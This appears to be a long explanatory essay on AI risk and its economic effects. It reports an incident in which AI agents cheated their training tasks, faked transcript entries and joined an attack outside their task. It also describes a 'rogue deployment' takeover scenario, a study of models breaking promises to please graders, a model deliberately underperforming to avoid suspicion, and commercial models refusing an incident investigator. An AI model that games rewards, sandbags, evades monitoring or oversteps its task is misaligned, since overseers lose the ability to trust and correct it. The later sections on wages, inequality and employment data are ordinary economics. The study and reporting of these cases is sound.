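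The misalignment seems to have come from training. OpenAI searched its records and found that cheating had increased during the training runs that led to the incident. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. Developers had also deliberately trained the persistence that MIRI expects them to train, and agents allowed to work longer were more likely to join the message board.

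The METR findings also have weaknesses. Wijk and colleagues could not run the main model themselves, and their remit did not cover how its behaviour arose in training. There was far too much text for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse it. They caught it making mistakes and could not rule out that it had lied. The agents had also faked entries in about 7% of the transcripts, although the fakes the investigators found were small and obvious tests.

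Other companies' agents have also acted against their users' intentions. In May 2026, METR described 44 incidents in which agents did so deliberately, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given METR access to their most capable internal models for the study.

### How much an incident proves

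Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She expects that within another six months agents will probably be able to set up a "rogue deployment", in which they keep running secretly inside an AI company. They could then recruit newer models, weaken the monitoring and gradually gain control of a company that governments had come to depend on.

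It is hard to know what to make of "50% of the way" when nobody knows how much of the way is left. A more useful approach is to compare two views, that unregulated AI is almost certain to be fatal and that it is a serious but manageable risk. An observation supports the first over the second only if the first predicted it better. In Bayes' rule, the odds are the probability of the fatal view divided by that of the manageable view, and *E* is the observation:

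new odds = old odds × P(*E* | fatal) / P(*E* | manageable).

Suppose someone gives the fatal view a probability of 20%, or odds of 0.25. Someone who held that view in 2025 would have strongly expected agents to break out of a test before long, say with a probability of 90%. Someone who held the manageable view should also have thought it likely, say 60%, given how many agents companies were running and how hastily they were testing them. The ratio of these two probabilities is 1.5, so the odds rise to 0.375 and the probability to about 27%. These numbers are only illustrations, but they show why an alarming event can be weak evidence for near-certain doom if people holding either view would have expected it.

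Wijk and colleagues found little sign that the agents in the incident were trying to hide from people rather than from automated checks. This finding fits the manageable view somewhat better than the fatal one. If its probability is 0.7 on the manageable view and 0.5 on the fatal view, the estimate falls back to about 21%. The 0.5 figure should not be much lower, since MIRI expects serious concealment mainly from more capable systems.

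During the main phase of the attack, more than 90% of the agents on the board joined in quickly, often with no benefit to their own task. This is the most worrying detail for anyone who hopes that many separate AI systems will keep each other in check. Part of the explanation is that nobody had asked these agents to check each other. A separate model flagged most of the dangerous actions when OpenAI later had it review what the same agents had done.

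### Learning to please the grader

An automated grader produces the scores that shape a model during training. A model that pursues what its developers intend and one that pursues only a good score will behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell them apart.

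Researchers took two copies of the same model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the second copy's documents, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished. None of the documents described how an AI model had behaved, so the copies had no examples to imitate. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, and was given a programming task that it could finish only by breaking the promise. The difference in the copies' behavior shows how much the model's honesty depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

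Højmark and colleagues did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training.

| Stage of training | Broken promises if the grader rewards finishing | Broken promises if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any of the documents, so the documents had not taught it to lie. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty led it to keep its promise nine times out of ten, even though the documents said that the company's leadership preferred a finished task.

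The pattern also appeared in trivial choices, such as which quotation marks to use in a program. On average across 14 coding tests, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, while its choices between other authorities, such as users and company leaders, changed much less. The researchers also tested a smaller OpenAI model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat. On one such question of style, the original model shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and the cheating model by 86.

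However, the trend comes from a single training run, most of the tasks were short, and on two of the four main coding tests the increase was small or uncertain. Finished products also go through safety training, which these versions of o3 had not. That training may not fully solve the problem. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's documentation in which a Claude Mythos model gained access to the correct answers and deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

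*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, offers a possible theoretical explanation for why such habits might spread. Its mathematical framework for how traits spread during this kind of training predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward. If developers replace 10 kinds of task with 100, a model gets a tenth as much practice at a trick that works on only one kind, but it can still practise working out what the grader wants on all of them. More varied training is also the standard remedy for models that learn the wrong lesson, so if the prediction is right, that remedy could encourage reward seeking.

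There is some evidence that developers can control such behaviour. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked systems outside its task during ExploitGym. Adding the instructions and software that surround OpenAI's commercial products could cut the rate to less than a hundredth of that in the bare research setting. The result is preliminary, and OpenAI was testing its own product. It also doesn't show that the model has the right aims, and a model that behaves well because its instructions describe the limits is safe only as long as it keeps following them.

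The grader study distinguishes the two views slightly better than the Hugging Face incident does. MIRI argues that models will learn a proxy for what their developers want, so we might give the study's result a probability of 0.9 if the fatal view is right. Many people with the manageable view also worried about this, but others expected training to instil roughly the intended aims, so 0.5 seems fair if that view is right. Combined with the two ratios from the incident, this ratio of 1.8 would raise a 20% belief in the fatal view to about 33%. That increase is too large, because the findings overlap and rewarded cheating probably contributed to both.

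If this person puts the probability of mass harm at 95% if the fatal view is right and 20% if the manageable one is, their overall probability rises from 35% to about 44%. This is a substantial change for a year's evidence, but moving from 20% to 90% confidence in the fatal view would require a combined ratio of 36. A finding that grader-pleasing survives every kind of safety training and gets worse as models become more capable might be evidence that strong.

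### When people are the danger

The agents at OpenAI did a great deal of damage to security but almost no harm to people, because they were only pursuing a test score. A criminal or a hostile government could give similar agents a more harmful goal. OpenAI considers deliberate attacks by groups of agents a credible near-term threat and expects them to be more sophisticated than its own accident. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) lists public utilities, hospitals and financial firms among the likely victims.

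Anthropic had already acted on this worry in April 2026. Because its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, showed a leap in hacking ability, it gave access only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), found a real jump in the ability to exploit security flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. In June, after defenders had had a head start of about two months, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

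Hacking could hurt many people, but it is hard to see how it alone would leave most of the world worse off for long, whereas a weapon that spreads by itself could. The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio and colleagues states that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out in testing that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. This does not show that a novice could now succeed. Making such a weapon also takes materials and laboratory skill, and according to the report, it is difficult to judge how much these still hold people back.

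The physicist Michael Nielsen thinks this kind of danger is more fundamental than rogue AI. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), he argues that a deep understanding of nature is unavoidably useful for both good and harm. A superintelligence would speed up discovery, and some of the discoveries might be what he calls "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple ways to cause mass death. It would then matter little whether a machine or a person used the recipe. Alignment wouldn't solve the problem, since someone could build or modify a system to help with anything, and it might make things worse, because better-behaved AI attracts more customers and investment, which speeds up its development.

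Simple arithmetic shows how such knowledge could change the risk. Suppose that 1,000 people can start a deadly pandemic and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing so in a given year. The yearly risk is about 1%. If AI raises the number of people to 100,000 and nothing else changes, the yearly risk is about 63%. Nielsen's argument depends on whether such cheap recipes exist and whether people could defend against them, and both are unknown. The recipe for nuclear weapons, for example, is widely understood but still out of most people's reach, because enriched uranium and plutonium are very hard to make.

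A common reply is that AI helps defenders too, and the Hugging Face attack supports this. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that AI helped the company detect the intrusion and then reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. But the commercial models it first tried refused to help, because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company had to use GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run. Such safeguards can therefore hinder law-abiding defenders while attackers use models without them.

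The argument that AI also helps defenders is stronger for software than for biology. A fix for a software flaw can reach millions of computers within days, and defenders can use AI to search their own code for flaws before attackers do. A vaccine still has to be tested, manufactured and given to people, however quickly an AI system designs it. Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within days of the publication of the virus's genome in January 2020. American regulators authorised it in December, by which time the virus had killed well over a million people. Masks and cleaner indoor air work against many germs and don't have to be redesigned for each one, but governments would have to pay for them before they knew which germ was coming.

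## Could most people become poorer even if AI stays under control?

Geoffrey Hinton expects AI to make most people poorer even if nobody loses control of it or uses it as a weapon. According to Fortune, he told Senator Bernie Sanders in November 2025 that companies are investing about a trillion dollars in data centres and chips, and that one of the main ways to earn it back is to sell AI that does workers' jobs much more cheaply. NDTV reports that he blames the economic system for this, not the technology. He makes an exception for health care, because people would happily use five times as much of it if doctors became five times as efficient.

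Hinton predicts both that most people's work will lose its value and that no other income will make up for the loss. Economists have modelled the effect on pay in some detail. They have done much less to model who would own the machines, which matters at least as much.

### Why wages have kept up so far

In a competitive market, firms pay a worker roughly the value of the output that worker adds. Machines have mostly raised that value. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, explain this with hammers. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so as hammers become plentiful, hands become more valuable relative to hammers. People were the scarce input in production, and when output per worker grew, wages eventually grew too. In rich countries, owners of capital (everything productive apart from labour) have historically received between 20% and 40% of income.

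No economic law guarantees this, as the economist Anton Korinek points out in his talk *The economics of transformative AI*. If machines can do nearly every task, a new machine no longer needs a worker to run it. It is in effect an extra worker, and firms can build as many as they can afford.

### When machines can do every task

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models work as many small tasks, ranked by how much computing power a machine needs to do them. Machines gradually move up the ranking. Output requires all the tasks together, so the tasks in shortest supply limit it. At first, automation raises wages, because cheap machine work makes the remaining human work more valuable. But it also leaves people with fewer and fewer tasks. Eventually there are more than enough people for those tasks, and some have to compete directly with machines. From then on, a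 worker earns only what a machine would cost for the same work.

Investment counters automation's downward pressure on wages, because a larger stock of machines makes workers relatively scarce again. Wages therefore depend on how fast capital accumulates relative to automation. Korinek and Suh simulated this in four scenarios.

| Scenario | Wages |
|---|---|
| Machines take over about 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise along with output, by about 2% a year |
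| Machines can do everything within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Machines can do everything within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Machines take over many tasks quickly and the rest slowly | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

With Korinek and Suh's starting values, wages fall by nearly two thirds in the two scenarios with full automation, while output ends up growing by 18% a year. These simulations leave out general technological progress. When Korinek and Suh let AI do research too, the returns to all inputs rise, including wages. Adding a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, has the opposite effect. If its owners receive a tenth of income, wages peak after about ten years even in the slow scenario, in which people always have some tasks left.

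The typical household in this model both owns the machines and does the work, so it gets richer while its wages collapse. The model is about pay and doesn't show that anyone becomes poor.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a milder conclusion about pay. He assumes that AI can do any work, given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. Human work still has some value because it saves computing power that people can use for something else. In the long run, the most a person can earn is

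wage = computing power needed to replace the worker × value of a unit of computing power.

In Restrepo's model, output grows without limit but wages don't, so the labour share (the fraction of income paid to workers) falls towards zero. Yet Restrepo proves that total wages never fall below their level before AI. If they did, a group of workers could move to a zone without AI, produce what they used to produce, and earn their old pay.

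The two models disagree because workers in Restrepo's zone need only their own skills, while Korinek and Suh's workers also need capital. Capital becomes more expensive because investors could instead put their money into machines that do everything. With Korinek and Suh's numbers, the return on capital roughly triples, and workers who had to rent tools at that price would earn no more inside the zone than outside it. Restrepo accepts that if other resources are scarce, he can prove only that the total of wages and income from those resources does not fall. A farmer who owns her land could carry on as before, but a tenant would have to match the rent that a data centre would pay.

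Matthew Barnett goes further in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, arguing that wages could fall below what people need to survive. Before the Industrial Revolution, population growth pushed wages down to that level, but they could not stay below it for long because people starved and labour became scarce again. Machines would remove this floor if they could do the same work on less energy than a person needs. Barnett expects technological progress to hold wages up for many years, but not forever, since even 1% growth a year would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, which is implausible. He guesses there is a 1 in 3 chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance that they will within 100.

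### Work that people might keep

A common reply is that people will always have a comparative advantage in something. The economist Noah Smith makes this argument in Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, though he considers well-paid work for everyone possible, but not guaranteed. Suppose an hour on a cluster of chips can produce $1,000 worth of drug research, or do bookkeeping that would take a person 50 hours. Using the chips for bookkeeping means giving up $1,000 of research, or $20 for each human hour they replace. So it makes sense to pay a bookkeeper up to $20 an hour, even though AI is far better at the job. In a reply to a reader on Noahpinion, Smith emphasises that this opportunity cost, not the price of the chips, protects the bookkeeper. Chips can become much cheaper to make without lowering the opportunity cost, as long as people keep finding valuable uses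 for them.

The same calculation shows that the work left to people could pay very little. If chips become so plentiful that an extra hour of chip time adds only $100 worth of research, the bookkeeper's work is worth $2 an hour. The result is the same if better software lets the chips do 500 hours of bookkeeping in an hour. *Why I'm worried about job loss*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that comparative advantage guarantees nothing about wages, the number of jobs or who receives the gains. This is correct, and it also follows from Restrepo's formula. People would have work, but their pay would depend on how scarce computing power remained.

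People may also prefer to have humans do some jobs. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas and Philip Trammell, opens with the idea that such "relational" work may stay scarce. Korinek and Suh find that wages could keep growing even when machines could do everything, if enough jobs, such as priest and judge, were reserved for humans. Restrepo doubts that the preference for humans is very strong where results matter. He asks whether parents would deny a sick child a much better diagnosis because it lacked the human touch. He thinks people are more likely to keep doing hospitality work and live performance, although pay for that work would still have a ceiling.

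### A forecast for America in 2030

Full automation may be a long way off. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from The Anthropic Institute, models the United States up to 2030 without attaching probabilities to its scenarios. In the most extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Output is 32% higher than it would have been without AI, and labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%. Since 1.32 × 0.45 is about 0.6, workers as a group receive about as much as they would have without AI, and all the extra income goes to owners of capital.

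The average wage is nearly 10% higher than without AI. Wages in cognitive jobs, such as management, sales and office work, are 11.5% lower, but wages in all other jobs are 34% higher. Roughly 60% of American workers have cognitive jobs, so most workers could earn less even though the average wage rises. Unemployment reaches 11.9%. The gains in other jobs depend on the model's assumption that robots don't improve quickly enough to compete with electricians and builders.

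The average wage also depends on how quickly investment responds to higher returns. In this scenario, it is 9% lower than without AI if the supply of capital responds weakly, and 30% higher if it responds without limit. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of output would fully compensate cognitive workers and still leave everyone else more than 20% ahead. America spends roughly that share of its output on public pensions and health insurance for the elderly combined, but no country has made transfers on that scale in response to a new technology.

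### Who owns the machines

Suppose a country produces 100 and its workers receive half. If AI triples output to 300 but the labour share falls to 10%, workers' total pay falls from 50 to 30. Whether they become poorer overall then depends on how much capital they own.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 300 |
| Total pay | 50 | 30 |
| Income from capital | 50 | 270 |

Total pay falls by 40%, from 50 to 30, even though output triples. With a labour share of 10%, output would have to grow fivefold, to 500, to keep pay level. But a tax of about 7.4% on capital income would cover the workers' loss of 20 and still leave the owners with 250, five times as much as before. A collapse in wages therefore makes most people poorer only if they own very little and the government transfers very little to them.

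The figure of 300 already accounts for lower prices, so cheaper goods do not change this example. They would matter if the fall in pay were measured in money. If money wages fell by 40% and the prices of what workers buy fell by 50%, workers could buy 20% more than before. But prices would probably fall unevenly. Someone who spends most of her income on food and rent gains little from free software, and her rent may rise if machines compete for land.

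In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that full automation will probably make most people vastly better off even if their wages collapse, because people also receive income from other sources, such as investments. All three work at Mechanize, a company trying to automate jobs, so they have an interest in the claim. In the example, a household's pay falls by 40%, while its income from capital rises 5.4-fold if its investments do as well as the average. The household then breaks even if about a twelfth of its original income came from capital.

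Most people don't own the right kind of capital. According to Trammell and Patel, the richest 1% of Americans own 54% of the publicly traded shares held by households, and the poorest half own 1%. About 50% of the wealth of that poorest half is property, usually their own homes, and ordinary houses aren't useful to robots. Investors in private companies may do best, but small savers mostly can't buy shares in those companies.

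Trammell and Patel expect the gap to keep widening once machines can replace all labour. In the past, when the rich accumulated capital, they drove down its returns and raised wages. Full automation would end this effect, and people who started rich and saved most would get further ahead of everyone else. Trammell and Patel think the Gini coefficient of income, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1 when one person receives everything, might settle around 0.95 even if everyone saved equally and earned the same return. The highest ever recorded for a country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. But they note that wages could still be very high in absolute terms, so their prediction about inequality gives more support to Hinton's claim that a few people will become much richer than to his claim that most will become poorer.

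In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) considers a labour share near zero a very special case. It requires either that people have no comparative advantage in anything or that capital keeps earning enough to attract new investment, however much of it there already is. Rapid progress makes the second condition harder to meet because it also makes equipment obsolete. If machines lose 30% of their value each year and savers want a 3% return, new machines must always earn at least 33% a year. Otherwise capital stops accumulating, perhaps when it receives 70% or 80% of income. In the example above, if the labour share were 25% instead of 10%, total pay would rise from its original 50 to 75. Pay would rise at any labour share above one sixth.

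Albrecht's objection to taxing capital is more troubling. Suppose savers always insist on the same return after tax. A 7.4% tax would then force firms to pay 8% more for capital. If capital receives nine times as much income as labour, even this small increase would eventually cut wages by about half. The tax would also raise less than expected because firms would use less capital, and workers would end up worse off than with no tax. This is an extreme case, since real savers are probably less responsive, and if machines earn far more than savers require, the tax would slow growth without stopping it. The 7.4% only measures the size of the gap, and governments might do better to fill it another way. Trammell and Patel acknowledge that in a fully automated economy, a flat tax on consumption, with the revenue shared equally among everyone, would not discourage saving. Restrepo suggests treating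 computing power as a public resource and sharing its returns.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, thinks a very small tax would let everyone live in great comfort if people stay in control of the AI and governments can collect the tax. His main criticism of Trammell and Patel is that they take both conditions for granted. Whether the machines' owners would agree to share depends on how much power everyone else still has. Hinton says a basic income would not replace the dignity and purpose people get from work.

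### Countries that own no AI

A national tax helps only people whose country has something to tax. If the machines and their owners are in America or China, a government in a poor country can tax its own citizens' spending, but this mostly redistributes an already small national income. Taxing natural resources would help some countries, although Trammell and Patel estimate that resources account for only about 5% of world income, and foreigners own many of the resources in developing countries.

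Poor countries would not necessarily become poorer than they are today. A country that made little use of AI would resemble Restrepo's zone, and if its people owned their land and tools, they could carry on much as before. It could still lose export industries such as call centres, and its savers might invest abroad for higher returns. The bigger loss would be future growth. Poor countries have been catching up because they have plenty of underused labour, which becomes much more productive with imported equipment and know-how. Trammell and Patel argue that if machines can replace labour, this advantage disappears and countries' incomes stay roughly in proportion to their starting capital. Compared with the current trend, slower growth would be a harm even if nobody's income fell.

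Collecting a tax on capital would also be harder than it is today. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries. One raises its tax, so he puts all his new investment in the other. His capital in the low-tax country would grow to twice his capital in the high-tax one in around a decade with a 5% return, but in one year with a 100% return. Robot factories also don't need a local workforce, so they could be built almost anywhere. Trammell and Patel conclude that an effective tax on capital would need strong international coordination, and that a tax haven might soon grow too powerful for other countries to punish.

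A tax agreement would have to be separate from strict global regulation, which limits how capable AI becomes. Limits could protect wages by slowing automation. Korinek and Suh find that this can bring workers significant gains, but that it gives up a growing share of potential output. Limits would also do little for people whose countries fall behind because they cannot afford the AI that remains legal. A tax agreement could preserve output and share it, but it wouldn't make AI any safer.

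The sums needed are small. The earlier example can be extended to the whole world, where the poorest half of adults receive 8% of income. If all of that income were pay and it fell by 40%, replacing the loss would take about 1.2% of the world's capital income, or 1.1% of its output. But rich countries have shown little willingness to give even that much. Most have never met the United Nations' 1970 target of spending 0.7% of national income on aid.

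The political scientist Majid Rafizadeh is more hopeful. He expects AI to widen the gap between countries at first, but cheap AI could later give farmers advice about their crops and help health workers diagnose illnesses in places with few doctors. He also expects the many people who lose out to use votes, protests and unrest to force governments to share the gains. That pressure could work inside a country that owns the machines, but people in Malawi can't vote in American elections, and their protests would put little pressure on the American government.

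## What do past technologies and the data so far show?

Rafizadeh expects a few people to gain from AI first while the rest have to wait, and the usual precedent is industrial Britain. Economic historians still disagree about how long British workers waited and what ended the wait. Data from the almost four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 show little change in total employment so far, but a marked fall in the hiring of young people for some kinds of office work.

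### Engels' pause

Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker in Britain rose by 46%, while real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12%. Robert Allen (2009), in *Engels’ pause*, named the period after Friedrich Engels, who wrote in 1845 that industrialists were growing rich on the misery of wage earners. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. By 1900, output per worker was about 2.8 times its 1780 level and real wages about 2.5 times, so wages had mostly caught up with output.

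But by Allen's figures, real wages did not grow between 1800 and 1830. The median person alive today is about 31, and a pause as long as the one from 1780 to 1840 would last longer than the rest of their working life.

Allen attributes the pause to a shortage of capital. The new machines and factories raised the profit rate from about 10% in the late eighteenth century to over 20% by the mid-nineteenth. In his model, only property owners save, so higher profits eventually pay for more investment. Capital per worker grew slowly until about 1830 and much faster afterwards. Once there was enough equipment for the new methods, wages rose in line with productivity. Other historians put more weight on luck. Bad harvests and the Napoleonic Wars made food expensive, tariffs on imported grain kept it expensive until 1846, and cheap American wheat brought prices down after 1870. Allen's simulations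 reproduce both the pause and the recovery without any of these events, so he suspects they were incidental.

Economic historians dispute these figures. In *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, Nicholas Crafts (2020) revises the growth of output per worker downwards and compares several estimates of real wages, including Charles Feinstein's, which is the source of the 12% figure, and higher ones by Gregory Clark and by Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf.

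| Estimate for Britain | Growth, 1780–1840 |
|---|---|
| Output per worker (Allen) | 46% |
| Output per worker (Crafts) | 38% |
| Real wages (Feinstein) | 12% |
| Real wages (Feinstein's pay data, Allen's price index) | 18% |
| Real wages (Humphries and Weisdorf) | 35% |
| Real wages (Clark) | 46.5% |

If Clark is right, there was no pause. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer the two highest estimates, but he thinks the usual account is wrong even with the lower ones, because there was so little growth to share. By 1820, after fifty years of famous inventions, output per worker had risen by about 16% and real wages by about 12%. If wages had kept pace with output, they would have been only about 4% higher than they were.

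Crafts also finds that labour's share of national income rose slightly, from 56% in 1800 to 60% in 1860, whereas Allen finds that it fell to 44%. They disagree because they adjust wages for different prices. Cotton cloth and other exports became much cheaper, but workers spent most of their money on food and rent. Pay kept up with output per worker over the long run when adjusted for the prices of everything Britain produced, but lagged behind when adjusted for the prices of what workers bought. Profits took a growing share of income, but according to Crafts, this came at the expense of landowners.

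Wages grew slowly, but without industrial growth they might have fallen. According to a model Crafts uses, Britain's rapid population growth between 1770 and 1820 would have cut real wages by about 25% in the economy of earlier centuries. Real wages instead rose by 12%, which left them almost 50% higher than the model predicts. However, the population might have grown more slowly without industrial growth.

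### Did power decide who gained?

Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, economists who shared the 2024 Nobel prize, argue in *Power and Progress* (2023) that whether new technology benefits most people depends on whether it creates new work for them as well as replacing old work, and on whether they have enough power to claim a share of the proceeds. In early industrial Britain, few men could vote and the law favoured employers. Later, railways and new industries created better jobs, while unions and a wider franchise helped workers to bargain. They also discuss the cotton gin, a machine for cleaning cotton, which made planters in the American South rich and made life worse for the enslaved people who grew the crop.

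British wage figures only partly fit Acemoglu and Johnson's account. Allen estimates that real wages grew by 0.86% a year between 1830 and 1860, before most working men could vote and before Parliament gave unions a secure legal status in 1871. In his model, capital accumulation is enough to end the pause in wage growth. Crafts disagrees with Allen on many points, but his figures fit Acemoglu and Johnson's account even less well, because even the most powerful union could not have won much while output per worker was growing by less than 0.4% a year.

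Neither objection applies to the cotton gin. Enslaved people had no claim on what they produced, and more investment would not have given them one. Power may therefore matter most when it is extremely unequal, and the pace of investment may matter more for people who are free to change employers.

Britain is also a narrow precedent, since only about 1% of the world's people lived there in 1800. British mills put many Indian hand-spinners and weavers out of work, and neither British unions nor British voting rights helped them. Broad gains reached more of the world in the twentieth century. In the decades after the Second World War, wages in rich countries rose about as fast as productivity, and later many poor countries grew quickly by adopting technology invented elsewhere.

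### Fewer first jobs

The best-known evidence that people are already losing work because of AI comes from American payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at firms that use the payroll company ADP. They ranked occupations by exposure, meaning how much of the work a language model could do or speed up, and compared the most exposed two-fifths with the rest. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the others. Young people's employment in the more exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. A year earlier the gap was 15%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

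Some details suggest that AI is responsible. Young people's employment fell behind in occupations where users hand whole tasks to AI, but not where they mostly use it for help. The gap remains after excluding technology firms, and rising interest rates don't explain it. Employers have hired fewer beginners rather than dismissing more, and base pay has hardly changed.

There are also reasons for caution. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and when Brynjolfsson and colleagues allow for this, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrinks from 18% to 9%. The smaller figure is better if disrupted schooling during the pandemic hurt young graduates' prospects, but it understates AI's effect if AI hurts graduates in particular because it is good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks. Exposed occupations also boomed during the pandemic, so some decline was due anyway,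 although the boom had unwound by late 2022 and the decline continued for more than three years afterwards. The biggest problem is that between 2022 and 2024 the gap was only about 2 percentage points in the American Community Survey, a national survey, compared with 13 in the ADP sample.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive, not causal. They found no widespread loss of jobs, and total employment in their sample rose by about 6%. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only 2%, because growth in less exposed occupations made up for most of the losses.

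In France, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28.3% in the occupations most exposed to AI between November 2022 and March 2026, and by 7.5% in the least exposed. Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* takes these figures from a study of more than 1,500 occupations by the Banque de France and the business school HEC. The gap between the most and least exposed occupations was about 21 percentage points for these young workers, but only about 4 for workers over 50. Young people in exposed occupations also left permanent jobs less often, which partly offset the fall in hiring. The Banque de France's own summary, *Generative AI*, reports that total employment at firms that use AI intensively does not differ significantly from that at other firms.

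The French study cannot establish that AI caused the fall either. According to Alliancy's *Les recrutements des jeunes décrochent dans les métiers exposés* (2026), the study's only measure of how intensively firms used AI dates from the start of 2026, long after hiring had begun to diverge. Higher interest rates, remote work and a correction in the technology sector may have contributed.

Canadian data, by contrast, show little evidence that AI is the main reason employers are hiring fewer young people. If it were, hiring should have fallen most in the occupations where AI can replace them. Statistics Canada compared the six months before November 2022 with the six months before August 2026. Among people aged 15 to 29, the hiring rate fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with little exposure to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3% in jobs where AI could substitute for workers (HeadTopics, *StatCan study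 finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*). Tahsin Mehdi, an economist who worked on the study, said that American tariffs and changes in immigration were also affecting the job market, and that firms may have hired too many programmers in 2020 and 2021.

These results are compatible if AI reduces hiring by an amount small enough for local conditions to hide. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) concludes that studies cannot yet determine the total effect, because firms still make only modest use of AI and too little time has passed.

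### Call centres

Call-centre jobs are a better guide to how the median person worldwide is doing than office jobs in rich countries, because for years they gave people in poorer countries a way into formal office work. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* puts worldwide call-centre employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment has fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters, after not doing so in any of the previous 62. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment tracked other office employment before ChatGPT and has since fallen behind it.

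The timing suggests AI may have played a part, but call centres also differ from other offices in ways unrelated to AI. There is clearer evidence on what happens to workers who leave. In the middle-income countries, about 11% of those who move to another job go into technical support, software or similar work, where median pay is 7% to 13% higher. Half go into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

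The Philippines, which depends on this industry more than almost any other country, has so far escaped the decline. Its outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and is still expanding, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). If AI let every worker handle 15% more calls, the same number of calls would need about 13% fewer workers, so employment could grow only if the amount of work grew by more than 15%. Rich countries may be sending more of their remaining calls to the Philippines to save money. If so, Filipino workers could be gaining jobs from the same cost-cutting that will later threaten them, but the industry's totals don't separate the effect of AI from other causes.

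### Growth, productivity and pay

The AI boom has added less to the American economy than its size suggests. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate what would have happened without it. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but about three quarters of the extra spending went on imports, which do not count towards American output. Higher interest rates also held back other investment. Overall, Furman estimates that the AI boom raised GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of the stock market boom, and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points.

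This estimate covers only the extra demand from building data centres and from richer shareholders. It leaves out any gain from using AI, so it doesn't measure whether AI makes workers more productive. Furman thinks there are signs that it does, but calls them "debatable and not large". The boom could also reverse. In the model, growth would be about half a percentage point lower the following year if both the building and the share gains disappeared. Seven companies account for about two fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT appeared. The share gains have gone mostly to people who were already rich, because the poorest half of Americans own almost no shares.

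American productivity has grown faster than before the pandemic. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter* (Cakir Melek and Miller, 2026) finds faster productivity growth in industries that use more AI, but AI use explains little of the overall improvement, most of which comes from a small set of industries. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a review by Federal Reserve staff, attributes the improvement mainly to factors that predate generative AI. The staff nevertheless expect AI to have large and lasting effects on productivity, and think most of the transition lies ahead.

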